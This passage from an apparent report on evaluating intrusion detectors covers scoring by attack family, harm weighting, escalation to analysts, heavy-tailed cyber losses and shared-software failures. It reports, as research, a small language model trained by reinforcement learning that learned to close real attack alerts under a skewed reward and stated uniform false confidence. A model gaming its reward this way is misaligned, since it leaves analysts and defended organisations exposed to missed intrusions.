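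The simplest remedy is to publish the two detection rates separately, so that buyers can apply their own weights. Separate rates also show sharp drops that an overall average would obscure. On ten attack types that Canale wrote after tuning the rules, the tuned rules' detection rate fell from 85% to 22%, and that of the system combining weak signals fell from 97% to 30%.

Separate scores still depend on which attacks the experimenter counts as unseen, as the SQL injection test by Wilkie and colleagues showed. Benchmark builders can reduce this problem if they define the attack families themselves and name the closest relative of each unseen attack still in the training data.

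### Scoring the worst families

An average over unseen families lets a detector make up for one disastrous family with an easy one. An attacker who knows about the weak family will simply use it. This is an argument for scoring a detector on its worst family, or on the average of its few worst. Applying both rules to Zaro's results for the six unseen families gives:

| Detector | Average of all six | Average of its two worst | Worst family |
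|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 76.2% | 52.7% | 48.1% |
| XGBoost | 40.2% | 6.5% | 4.2% |
| 1D-CNN | 25.8% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| FT-Transformer | 22.8% | 3.1% | 2.3% |

The random forest now scores about eight times as high as XGBoost, instead of twice as high. The two neural networks swap places, but both do so badly that the swap hardly matters. XGBoost's average of 40.2% came largely from two kinds of denial-of-service attack that it caught nearly every time.

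A worst-family score is very sensitive to luck. If a detector with a true 60% chance of catching any attack were tested on 20 families with ten independent attacks in each, the chance that it would catch three or fewer in a given family is about 5.5%. The chance that its worst score would be 30% or lower is therefore 1 − 0.945²⁰, or about 68%. The score also tends to fall as builders add families, which penalises more thorough benchmarks.

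Averaging the scores of the worst few families is steadier than taking the minimum, and is probably the better choice for most benchmarks. Using the worst fifth seems reasonable with 20 families, but with only six the result is barely different from the minimum.

People can also merge or drop attack families to improve the score. Pooling XGBoost's results on password guessing (4.2%) and distributed denial of service (100%) as "high-volume attacks" would turn its worst result into a respectable one. A small family may also be left out for legitimate reasons, as infiltration was from Zaro's test, and the worst score then doesn't cover it.

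### Weighting by harm and by delay

Missing an intruder who installs a cryptocurrency miner does much less harm than missing one who encrypts a hospital's records. A harm-weighted score weights each attack by the harm it would cause, then calculates what share of the total harm comes from attacks the detector caught. For detectors A and B, this has the same effect as changing the mix of known and unseen attacks. If 10% of attacks are unseen but each does ten times as much harm as a known one, they account for 53% of the total harm, and B scores 77% to A's 59%. B still scores higher if an unseen attack does only about 20% more harm than a known one.

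The same sum can include false alarms. *Is F1 Score Suboptimal for Cybersecurity Models?* (2024) proposes a score that combines precision, the detection rate and the ratio of the cost of a miss to that of a false alarm. Unlike F1, this score is directly proportional to the total cost of a detector's mistakes. Users must also state the cost ratio, whereas F1 has a built-in trade-off that few people have thought about.

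The weakness of weighting scores by losses is that someone has to estimate those losses. A vendor whose product is good at stopping ransomware has an incentive to argue that ransomware is the costliest attack. Unforeseen attacks have no record of losses to base an estimate on, and a few extreme events may make up much of the total. It would be sensible to publish the ranking under several sets of loss estimates to see whether the leader changes.

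Delay matters because many attacks do more damage the longer they run. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) increases the cost of an attack until the defender detects it, then adds the cost of false alarms and of running the detector. In an example with 12 attacks, a fast detector that used a lot of data cost $12,260 in total, and a medium-speed one that used as much data cost $12,340. A medium-speed detector that used less data scored better than both. This result depends on how quickly damage is assumed to grow, and speed would be worth far more against an attack that spreads in minutes.

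Averaging delay over only the detected attacks rewards detectors for missing difficult ones. Suppose a 24-hour test contains ten attacks. One detector catches two of them after a minute each and misses the rest, while another catches nine after 30 minutes each. Averaged over detected attacks, the delay is one minute for the first detector and 30 minutes for the second. If each missed attack counts as a 24-hour delay, the averages become 19.2 hours and 2.9 hours. Delay, like detection, should also be measured under a limit on alerts, because a detector that raises alarms constantly would "catch" every attack immediately.

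### When to pass a doubtful case to a human

A system that investigates alerts can close an alert as harmless or escalate it to a human analyst. A benchmark should give some credit for escalation, as it should for labelling an unfamiliar file "unknown".

Let p be the probability that an alert is a real attack, L the loss if nobody stops it, and c the cost of having an analyst review it. Closing the alert costs p × L on average. Escalating it costs c, if the analyst recognises the attack in time. The system should therefore escalate when

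p × L > c, or equivalently p > c / L

When a missed attack costs far more than a review, the system should escalate even weak suspicions. For example, if a review costs $50 and a missed attack costs $1 million, it should escalate anything with more than one chance in 20,000 of being an attack.

The rule gives much less guidance for an unforeseen attack, because the loss is unknown. If the loss could be anything from $100,000 to $100 million, the threshold could be anything from one in 2,000 to one in two million. At one in two million, the system would escalate almost everything, and the analysts would again face the 100,000 false alarms. The probability is also a guess when the system has seen nothing similar. The analyst might not recognise the attack either, so a review is worth less than the rule assumes.

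A fixed alert budget removes part of the difficulty. If analysts can review 100 alerts a day, the system only has to send them the 100 with the highest p × L. It can rank alerts with roughly equal losses by probability alone, without estimating L. But it still has to identify which alerts could cause far larger losses than the others, and there may be no way to tell when an attack is new.

Canale's experiments show what can happen when the points for escalation are badly set. In one, a small language model learned to triage alerts (decide which ones analysts see) through reinforcement learning, trying answers and earning points for good ones.

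| Model's decision | If the alert is an attack | If the alert is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Close it | −1 | +1 |
| Send it for review | +0.5 | 0 |
| Call it an attack | +1 | −0.5 |

If an alert has probability p of being an attack, closing it earns (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p on average and sending it for review earns 0.5p, ignoring some points for citing the right evidence. Closing scores higher than review when p is below 40%, and calling the alert an attack scores highest when p is above 50%, so the model has a reason to send an alert for review only between 40% and 50%. The scoring therefore rewards a model for closing every alert with a 39% chance of being an intrusion, which no security team would want.

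Before this training, the model wrongly closed 36% of the alerts about attack types it had not trained on. After it, the model wrongly closed between 43% and 86% of them in six runs. Canale suggests that the model learned to follow the incentive, which fits the results but has not been confirmed. Raising the penalty for closing an attack from 1 to 5 lowers the break-even point to about 15%, yet two runs with that penalty still wrongly closed 43% and 70% of these alerts. The fine-tuned models also reported a confidence of 0.9 for every answer, so their stated confidence could not be used to apply the escalation rule.

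A system can collect credit for escalation by escalating everything, so each escalation should use up part of the alert budget. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) defines a useful additional measure, the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision. This share would rise quickly if a system escalated many uncertain cases to a busy team.

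The opposite fault is closing too many alerts, which the usual figures can hide. In another of Canale's experiments, larger language models removed about 90% of the false alarms they reviewed, but they also left between 31% and 44% of the detected attacks without any alert. A benchmark should count the attacks lost this way as well as the alerts closed.

Canale had more success with a rule fixed in advance. The riskiest alerts went straight to analysts, and Gemini 4 could close one of the others only if it was at least 90% confident. Over three simulated worlds, false alarms fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day, and the model missed none of the 25 attacks whose detection depended on its decisions. On three new worlds, it missed four of 23. But even a generous escalation rule can't catch an attack that never raises an alert, and the complete system detected only 17% of the attacks of types held out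 from tuning.

### How to win by flagging almost everything

*Toward Autonomous SOC Operations* (Saju and Azim, 2026) tested how well language models and older classifiers separate "critical" log entries from the rest. Qwen3-Next-80B found 95.8% of the critical entries, the most of any model, but also wrongly flagged 77.6% of the non-critical ones. Its F1 score was 0.610, compared with 0.515 for the best of the five older classifiers.

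This was possible because 40% of the entries were critical. Out of 1,000 entries, the model would flag 383 of the 400 critical ones and 466 of the 600 others, so nearly half its alerts would be right. A program that flagged every entry would score 0.571 and also beat all five classifiers. Saju and Azim call the model's false-positive rate "operationally prohibitive" and recommend a combination of three other models, which found 70.8% of the critical entries with a false-positive rate of 12%.

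On the network with 10 million events a day, the same rates would give Qwen3-Next-80B about 7.8 million false alerts and the combination 1.2 million. Qwen3-Next-80B would catch 25 more of the 100 malicious events. For that to be worth the extra false alerts, a miss would have to cost more than 260,000 times as much as a false alarm. In the original data, where critical entries are common, a factor of four is enough. (A critical entry is not necessarily an attack, so this comparison only illustrates the effect of the base rate.)

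A subtler version is to flag only what is unfamiliar. This is tempting in a test of unforeseen attacks because every unseen attack is unfamiliar and, in most benchmarks, very little else is.

In *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026) compared four learned detectors with a rule that flagged any program whose name or file location was absent from the training data. They tested all five on recordings of what programs did on computers under attack. The rule had the best F1 score on all four datasets from DARPA.

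The victory is less impressive than it sounds, because the rule's F1 ranged from only 0.006 to 0.273 and the learned detectors had very cautious thresholds. On the dataset with the most informative records, lowering the threshold of the researchers' own model raised its F1 from 0.25 to 0.62. Guerra and colleagues don't propose the rule as a defence, because an intruder who uses only programs already on the machine would get past it. But it would be a reasonable starting point for a developer who wanted to top such a benchmark.

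### Harmless surprises

Flagging everything unfamiliar works in a benchmark because the harmless data in the test closely resemble those in training. On a real network, harmless activity changes as people install new software, reorganise departments and replace servers. *PIDSMaker* (2026) notes that existing datasets rarely label such harmless oddities as a separate class, and recommends doing so. Builders can then measure directly whether a detector mistakes new activity for malicious activity.

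In *Impact of Benign Connectivity Variations on Intrusion Detection* (2026), Ha, Beuster and colleagues ran a small test of this kind on encrypted traffic between industrial machines over a private 5G network. They trained four detectors on ordinary traffic and attacks, then tested them on recordings with events absent from the training data, in which devices disconnected and reconnected or briefly lost service. False-positive rates rose from 3.5–4.9% to 8.0–9.2%. All four detectors had the problem, so choosing a different learning method would not have solved it. The size of the increase depends on how often such events occur, and these recordings had two in about ten minutes.

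Software gives a more extreme example. Canale trained a malware detector called MalConv, which reads the raw bytes of a program, and then tested it on harmless programs built with tools missing from its training data. MalConv flagged 29.9% of them as malware, compared with 0.09% of harmless programs built with familiar tools. This reverses the held-out-family test by keeping a family of harmless software out of training. A detector that used facts about each program's structure did far better, so the test separates good designs from bad ones.

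Harmless new activity can also hide attacks. Canale's system for combining signals gave less weight to warnings that fired often. When the simulated company installed 300 new harmless programs a day, the "new program" warning stopped being informative, and detection of attacks that used new malicious programs fell from 70% to 5%. A benchmark with little new software would not have revealed this weakness.

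Builders could use three kinds of test data: attacks, ordinary activity, and harmless activity absent from training. A simple score is the percentage of unseen attacks flagged minus the percentage of new harmless events flagged. A detector that flags everything unfamiliar scores 100 − 100 = 0, the same as one that flags nothing. A detector that catches 60% of the unseen attacks and flags 10% of the new harmless events scores 50. The alert budget must still apply, because new harmless events vastly outnumber attacks on a real network, and 10% of them may be more than anyone can review.

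The harmless novelties have to be as surprising as the attacks. If developers know that the test includes a reorganised department, they will train for that. The benchmark's builders also need to produce both kinds of novelty in the same way, or a detector may learn to spot traces of the simulator instead of the attacks. The best source of harmless novelties is probably a record of real changes, such as software updates and office moves, that the builders keep private until the test.

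In *How Far Should We Need to Go* (2026), an evaluation in industrial settings, about half of the false alarms from two detectors came from harmless activities that were rare in the training data. Others came from activity that had never occurred before, such as a user downloading many images during an online meeting. A fair test should therefore include both rare harmless activity, such as a yearly backup, and new harmless activity, such as the addition of a server.

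Some harmless surprises deserve a human's attention. If an unknown administration tool appears on the payroll server at night, it is good practice to ask whether somebody installed it, even when the answer is yes. A benchmark can allow for this by giving a request to check a smaller penalty than a confident verdict of "attack", as long as both count against the budget.

### Don't most attackers use old methods?

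A security manager might object to putting so much effort into novelty when many attacks require no new idea from the attacker. CGTN (2026) reports that 31% of the data breaches in the latest yearly study by Verizon, the US telecoms company, began with an exploited vulnerability. Many of these breaches could have been prevented. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of those known to be exploited, and the median time to fix one was 43 days. *Compromised Logins Surge as the Most Common Entry Point for Ransomware* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the security company Sophos found ransomware attacks began more often with phishing, password guessing and other attacks on identities than with software flaws.

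AI hasn't obviously led attackers to use more unusual techniques yet. TechTarget reports that when Verizon and Anthropic classified what attackers used AI for, less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted actions involved uncommon techniques. *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (Sanabria, 2026) argues that opportunistic attackers don't need to create zero-days while flaws that are years old still give them enough targets.

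If only 2.5% of attacks were unseen, detector A would score 98.0% to detector B's 94.1%, and the manager would seem to be right. B would score higher only if an unseen attack did more than about five times as much harm as a known one. That is possible, but the breach counts can't show it because they record incidents, not losses.

The 2.5% is weak evidence about unforeseen attacks, though. It describes actions that investigators noticed and matched to techniques in ATT&CK. A truly new technique has no entry there, so analysts may file it under the nearest familiar one. Breach statistics have a similar bias because they leave out undiscovered intrusions, and a new method is more likely to go undiscovered than an old one.

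Even an ordinary attack may be new to a particular detector. A figure in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) implies that many attackers arrive long before the median organisation has installed a fix. Rapid7, a security company, puts the average delay before attackers exploit a serious flaw at three days. A detector that finished training last month has no examples of those exploits, though the intruder's actions after entry may well be familiar.

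Attackers also choose old methods because they work. Sanabria's rule of thumb is that they avoid extra work unless forced, and he expects them to adopt AI quickly if it can do the whole job. If defenders fix the old weaknesses, or if AI makes new attacks as easy as old ones, the mix of old and new attacks will change. Verizon's report says that AI is mainly scaling up techniques "defenders already know how to detect", but adds that this assessment may already be out of date. Its breach data end in October 2025, before AI models began finding flaws in large numbers.

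The objection is still right about priorities. A company that has left three quarters of its known exploited flaws at least partly unfixed will probably gain more from fixing them than from buying detector B. Fixing them also helps against some surprises, because an intruder who gets in through an unknown flaw often relies on old weaknesses afterwards. This is a good reason to keep the score for known attacks prominent and to set a high minimum for it. Unseen attacks still need to be scored, because otherwise the company could not tell whether its detector was more like A or B when the mix of attacks changed.

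## How much can a benchmark say about rare disasters?

A detector could get a perfect score on a benchmark and still offer little protection against the rare attack that does more damage than all the others together. A detector that catches all six attack families in a test could still miss more than a third of all families. Losses from cyber incidents are so uneven that a detector could stop 99% of attacks and fail to prevent most of the damage. Attackers can search for whatever a detector misses, and one fault can affect every organisation that uses the same product. Forecasting methods can extrapolate from a test's results, but each assumes that the future will resemble the past in a particular way.

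### No misses in 300 attacks

Suppose a detector misses a share p of all attacks. If a benchmark contains n attacks, chosen independently and at random, the chance that the detector catches every one is (1 − p)ⁿ. A poor detector could get lucky, so statisticians ask how large p could be before a perfect result became very unlikely. If "very unlikely" means 5%, then

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

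This value of p is the 95% upper bound on the miss rate. For large n it is close to 3/n.

| Independent trials without a miss | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A vendor whose product caught all 300 attacks in a test can therefore claim a miss rate of no more than about 1%, provided that the attacks were independent, which they rarely are. Detectors tend to catch or miss most of a family of attacks together, as Zaro's repeated runs showed. If the 300 attacks came from six families of 50, and the product caught or missed each family as a whole, the last 49 attacks in each family would add no information. The test would amount to six trials, and the vendor could claim only that the miss rate was no more than 39%.

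Most cases fall between these extremes. With m attacks in each family, the effective number of independent trials is roughly n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between results in the same family. If ρ is 0.5, the 300 attacks provide about as much evidence as 12 independent ones, and the bound is about 22%. Adding more attacks from the same six families hardly helps, because even 3,000 would still be equivalent to about 12.

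A buyer who expects more attacks from the same six families can count attacks, but one who worries about a seventh family should count families. That buyer would need 299 families without a miss to get the bound down to 1%. Malware researchers have enough families (the McNdroid collection covers 1,354), but Zaro's test of network detectors had only six.

Even 299 families would support the bound only if the benchmark's builders had drawn them at random from all the families the detector will meet. Nobody can do that for future attacks, because there is no list to draw from. Builders instead pick families they have heard of and can reproduce. The bound accounts only for bad luck in a random draw, so it is the most favourable figure a clean result can justify.

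### What aircraft software can teach

Engineers who build aircraft controls have faced a harsher version of this problem for decades. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test software whose failure could kill people. A typical requirement was a failure chance of one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. Software that just met it would run for an average of about ten billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of about 114 years.

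Repairing faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement still takes too long. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would need 23 repairs to meet the aircraft requirement, and finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood also concludes, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest".

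Intrusion detection is easier to test in one respect, because serious attacks are rare and a benchmark can replay years' worth of them in an afternoon. Butler and Finelli calculated that a requirement that takes more than a million years to check for a system receiving ten inputs a second takes 16 days for one receiving one input a month, if each test lasts a tenth of a second. If a company faces ten serious attacks a year and wants at most a 1% chance of missing any of them, it needs a miss rate of about 0.1%. Showing that a detector achieves this rate takes 3,000 independent attacks without a miss. A large company or a government could pay for that many test runs, but it could not obtain 3,000 attacks different enough from each other to count as independent.

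### When the worst 1% does most of the harm

These bounds count every miss equally. That is a serious problem if losses have a heavy tail, because the few attacks that a detector misses may include the ones that matter most. The usual model of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution, in which

chance that a loss exceeds x = (m/x)^α

where m is the smallest possible loss and α, the tail exponent, sets how quickly large losses become rare. With α = 1.1, a loss ten times as large is about 13 times as rare.

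When α is above 1, the worst fraction p of events accounts for a share p^(1 − 1/α) of the expected loss. These events have losses above m × p^(−1/α), and losses above any threshold average α/(α − 1) times the threshold, so their average loss is m × p^(−1/α) × α/(α − 1). Their share of the expected loss is p times that average, divided by the average of all losses, m × α/(α − 1), which simplifies to p^(1 − 1/α).

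| Tail exponent α | Share of expected loss from the worst 1% of events |
|---|---|
| 3 | 5% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 1.5 | 22% |
| 1.2 | 46% |
| 1.1 | 66% |

With α = 1.1, a detector that stopped 99% of attacks would still leave about two thirds of the expected loss in the worst case, where the attacks it missed were the most harmful 1%. If it missed a random 1% instead, it would leave only 1% of the expected loss.

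Real detectors are closer to the worst case if more harmful attacks are harder to catch, and there are reasons to expect them to be either harder or easier. An attack that spreads to thousands of machines gives defenders thousands of chances to notice it, but an attacker with a large budget can pursue a valuable target and also pay for a new method. Attacks that defenders catch early also never become large losses, so the record of large losses consists mostly of attacks that defenders missed. Weighting a score by harm would help only if the benchmark contained attacks like these and its builders knew how much harm they caused.

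If α is 1 or less, the formula no longer applies, because the expected loss is infinite. The average of past losses never stabilises, since every so often a new loss outweighs much of what came before. *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* (Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette, 2015) gives the rule of thumb that, in this case, the largest loss should be about (1 − α)/α times all the others combined. With α = 0.7, the largest loss would make up about 30% of the total.

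### How heavy is the tail?

Estimates of the exponent for real incidents fall on both sides of 1. The oldest use counts of stolen records, because few companies say what a breach cost them. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) found an exponent of 0.7 ± 0.1 for the number of personal identities lost per incident. The exponent was the same across organisation types and sizes.

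Wheatley and colleagues later studied 619 breaches of more than 50,000 records each, from 2007 to April 2015. These made up less than a tenth of all events but more than 99% of the stolen records. The estimated exponent fell from 0.57 to 0.37 over the period, so the tail was getting heavier. But they also found signs of a maximum size, about 200 million records in 2015, which would make the expected loss finite again. Their model for 2015 implies that the worst 10% of these large breaches account for about 87% of the records, and the worst 1% for about 28%. A cap on losses therefore weakens the case against a 99% detection rate, but makes little difference to the case against a 90% rate.

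Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, disagreed with Wheatley and colleagues about the shape of the distribution and the trend. They fitted more than 20 distributions to 2,253 US breaches, and only the log-normal passed their test. In a log-normal distribution the logarithms of the losses follow a bell curve, so huge losses are fairly common but the average is always finite. They also found that breaches had become neither larger nor more frequent in ten years. The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to, because only Edwards and colleagues included small breaches. The log-normal curve also fitted worst among the largest breaches, which are the ones that matter here.

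Studies of financial losses disagree as well. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2021) used a commercial database of 132,126 incidents and found exponents mostly below 0.5. *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, a 2024 review, cites estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses, compared with about 0.9 for one French insurer's shipping losses. But *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) analysed complaints about cybercrime, most of them about fraud, and its results correspond to an exponent of about 1.2, close to the figures for earthquake and flood insurance.

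Part of the disagreement may come from which losses become public. Malavasi and colleagues could use only 3,792 of their incidents, because the rest lacked a known loss or details of the company. If companies can hide small losses more easily than large ones, the published losses will make the tail look heavier than it is.

*Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) gives the most relevant estimate for disasters that strike many organisations together. It used a language model to find insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 that shared a cause, which produced more than 150 events with at least two victims each. A power law fitted to the number of victims per event, adjusted for the number of claims each year, had an exponent of 0.74, so an event ten times as large was about 5.5 times as rare. A log-normal curve fitted slightly better, but the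 difference was far from significant.

Henderson and colleagues then extrapolated to an event 100 times as large as the MOVEit incident of 2023, in which criminals stole data from many organisations through a flaw in one file-transfer product. They expect the larger event about once in 206 years and estimate that it would cost around $200 billion. When they repeated the calculation on random resamples of the data, the standard deviation of the estimated interval was 621 years, three times the estimate.

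Henderson and colleagues' forecast for smaller disasters is easier to check. They expect an event ten times the size of MOVEit about every 28 years, but the catalogue of past catastrophes they used contains nine losses of that size since 1998. They respond that 82% of the catalogue's total losses date from 1998 to 2004 and that victim counts are only a rough guide to cost. Both points are fair, but they also give us reason to think that five fairly calm years of claims are too few to show how often bad years come.

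### What familiar data cannot teach

More data would narrow some of these estimates, but mathematical results show limits on detecting unfamiliar attacks that no amount of data can overcome. Fang, Li and colleagues asked when an algorithm trained only on familiar data can learn to recognise unfamiliar data in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), which extends a 2022 conference paper. In intrusion detection, "familiar" would cover everything in the training data, including known attacks. They call the task learnable if some algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the best possible result as its training data grow, at a rate that holds for every permitted combination of familiar and unfamiliar data.

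"Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?" proves that detecting unfamiliar data is not learnable if that data can be anything at all, because it can then overlap with familiar data. For example, an intruder with a stolen password might log in at nine in the morning and open the same files as the employee would. Whether a detector should flag such logins depends on what share of them come from intruders, and training data without any of these intruders cannot show that.

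Ruling out overlap is not enough. Fang and colleagues prove a second impossibility result for data that never overlap, under three conditions:

1. The detector chooses its rule from a set of limited complexity. (Formally, the set has a finite VC dimension, which means that there is a limit to how many inputs its rules can label in every possible way.)
2. For any input, at least one rule in the set would flag it as unfamiliar.
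3. There is no limit to how many different inputs a rule in the set can accept as familiar.

Ordinary neural networks generally meet these conditions when the range of possible inputs is unlimited. Any finite set of examples leaves gaps. Some contain harmless activity that has not come up yet and others contain attacks, and the examples do not show which is which.

The task becomes learnable under narrower conditions, such as when there are finitely many possible inputs and the set of rules includes almost every way of dividing them. It is also learnable when the familiar data can take only a limited number of forms, provided that a single rule does nearly as well as possible on the familiar data and, at the same time, on every kind of unfamiliar data that might appear with it. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one method to work everywhere.

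Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, offer the best reply. They prove that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar data is not enough for learning, however complex the detector. But they show that learning is possible if unfamiliar data always lie at least some known distance from familiar data. Their detector accepts an input if it is closer than that distance to a training example and flags everything else. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the examples fill in the range of harmless activity. The amount of data needed may differ between networks, and no single limit holds for all of them unless harmless activity has a limited range.

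This may explain why detectors often work better than the impossibility results suggest. Many new attacks do look very different from ordinary traffic. The results of Fang and colleagues rule out a guarantee for every possible attack, but they don't rule out success against most of them. But the reply depends on a minimum distance that attackers have an incentive to violate. Port-scan probes come close to violating it even when nobody has disguised them, because they can pass for ordinary connections. A benchmark can measure how far its own attacks lie from harmless traffic, but not how far an attack that nobody has seen would lie from it.

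### Attackers can look for the gap

Unlike hurricanes, attackers adapt when defences improve, which undermines the statistics of a fixed test. Suppose a detector misses a random 1% of attack variants. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is no higher than 1%, a defender needs to test about 300 attacks without a miss. But an attacker who can run the detector in private and try 300 variants has a 95% chance of finding at least one that gets through (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), and will then use only that variant. The benchmark's 1% is still correct as an average over variants, but it no longer describes the attacks the defender faces.

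Publishing what a test covers can have a similar effect. Imagine a detector that catches 95% of attacks by a common method and 20% of attacks by a rare one. If nine in ten attacks use the common method, the detector catches 87.5% of all attacks. Once attackers learn of the weakness and use the rare method half the time, it catches only 57.5%, though its score on the original benchmark is still 87.5%. If they all switch to the rare method, it catches 20%.

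Attackers cannot always get a copy of the detector, and experimenting on the target's own network may give them away. New methods also take time to develop, so a defender who closes the easier routes makes attacks harder even if a route remains. Schneier (2015), in *Evidence Shows Data Breaches Not Increasing*, describes US data in which malicious breaches of more than 500,000 records had grown neither larger nor more frequent. This would fit an arms race in which attackers and defenders keep pace, but it would also fit a decade in which neither side changed much, so it is only weak evidence that the two sides sometimes keep pace.

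Defenders can also react during an attack, which extrapolation from past losses may not account for. Henderson and colleagues note that during the NotPetya attack of 2017, companies that had heard about the first victims switched off their computers to avoid infection. They suggest that such reactions limit how large a disaster can get, so their own forecast may be too pessimistic. A recorded benchmark has only one victim, so it cannot include this kind of reaction.

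### When everyone runs the same software

NotPetya became so large because many organisations depended on the same software. In June 2017 attackers hid malicious code in an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program popular in Ukraine. Once inside a company, the malware spread by itself from machine to machine, using stolen passwords and a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed in March. It made the data on infected machines unusable. It reached international companies such as the shipping firm Maersk. The White House later put the damage at more than $10 billion.

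Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have a 1% chance a year of a complete failure in their security software. On average, ten will have one each year. If they all use unrelated products, a year with more than 25 failures is very unlikely. If they all use one product that fails everywhere at once, there are no failures in 99 years out of 100, and in the other year all 1,000 hospitals are hit. A benchmark that tests a single installation gives the same result in both cases. *Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age* (2021) describes cyber risks as both heavy-tailed and "tail-dependent", the latter meaning that extreme losses tend to occur together.

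In 2024 defensive software itself caused a mass outage. On 19 July the security company CrowdStrike sent out a routine update for its sensor, the program that watches customers' Windows computers for attacks. More than eight million systems crashed and kept restarting, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. About 99% of the Windows sensors were back online by 29 July, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

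The fault was in a feature CrowdStrike had added to detect new attack techniques (The Hacker News, 2024). These techniques abuse named pipes, a channel through which Windows programs pass data to each other. Cyber Security News' *CrowdStrike Publishes Technical Root Cause Analysis of Faulty Falcon Update* explains that the feature expected 21 inputs but the program's code supplied only 20. Tests missed the mismatch, partly because early versions accepted any value for the last input and so never had to read it. The July update required the program to read that missing value, and Windows crashed when it tried.

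A detection benchmark would not have revealed the mistake that caused the CrowdStrike outage. The new feature might even have raised CrowdStrike's score on unfamiliar attacks. The outage involved no attacker, yet it is the costliest cyber catastrophe of 2020 to 2024 in the catalogue that Henderson and colleagues used, at an estimated $1.7 billion.

Running two different products helps only if they miss different attacks. If each misses 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, only 1% will get past both, but if they miss the same attacks, the second product adds nothing. Butler and Finelli examined the same idea for aircraft, where engineers hoped to have several teams write separate versions of a program and let the versions vote. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than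 they would have if their failures were independent.

For very reliable software, no feasible test can settle whether failures are independent. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, two would fail together about once in ten billion hours. Even if they actually failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal a single joint failure.

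Detectors miss unseen families so often that part of this problem does not apply to them. A benchmark with enough families could measure how often two products miss the same ones. Its builders could publish that figure for every pair, which would help a buyer choose a second detector. The figure would not reveal a fault like CrowdStrike's, which went unnoticed for months and then affected customers all over the world on one day.

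### Forecasting beyond the test

Statisticians do have ways to estimate events more extreme than any in their data. Extreme value theory is the best established, and insurers and flood engineers use it routinely. It rests on a theorem about what happens above a high threshold. For a wide range of distributions, the amounts by which losses exceed the threshold follow nearly the same family of curves:

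chance that the excess is more than y ≈ (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

β sets the scale and ξ sets the shape. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and its exponent α is 1/ξ. If ξ is negative, there is a largest possible loss. An analyst can estimate both parameters using only the losses above the threshold.

The method assumes that the tail keeps a regular shape beyond the data and that future losses come from the same process as past ones. Wheatley and colleagues applied it to the 50 breaches of more than about 5.4 million records to get their maximum of 200 million. They expected this maximum to grow by half in five years, to roughly 300 million. They also warned that the method cannot account for kinds of event not yet in the data, and noted that Facebook alone held data on 1.4 billion users. In 2017 Yahoo revealed that a 2013 breach had affected all three billion of its accounts, ten times the projected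 maximum. The breach happened during the period they studied but was not yet public when they did their analysis.

Edwards and colleagues made their forecasts easier to judge by giving dates. They estimated about a 26% chance of a US breach of at least 80 million records in the three years from September 2015. Yahoo began disclosing breaches larger than that a year later. A single event cannot refute a forecast of 26%, but a long series of dated forecasts would show whether a model underestimated the chance of extreme events. Henderson and colleagues' model should be tested in the same way, particularly because its claims data end in 2024, before AI models began finding software flaws in large numbers.

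In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used a newer method, based on near misses, to predict whether a language model that behaved well in a small test would do something dangerous when it handled far more requests. A request that produces a harmless answer on one attempt might produce a harmful one once in 10,000, so they estimated this probability for each test request and looked at how the highest probabilities grew with the number of requests.

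The same idea could work for an agent that investigates incidents. Suppose the agent's chance of missing the attack is one in a million for the hardest of 100 incidents and one in 10,000 for the hardest of 1,000. The base-10 logarithms of these chances are −6 and −4, so the distance from zero has shrunk by a third. In the pattern that Jones and colleagues found, this distance keeps shrinking by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in the number of incidents. The hardest of 10,000 incidents would then be at about −2.7, a 0.2% chance of a miss, and the hardest of 100,000 at about −1.8, or 1.7%. The developer would have this warning even if the agent had missed nothing in the test.

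In the language-model experiments, 86% of misuse forecasts that extrapolated from 900 requests to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across the tests of the single worst request, forecasts were too low about a third of the time, which is the dangerous direction. Jones and colleagues had to assume that the test requests and the later ones came from the same source, and they acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt. The method could therefore predict a defending agent's rare failures on familiar kinds of incident, but not how the agent would handle a kind that was missing from the test.

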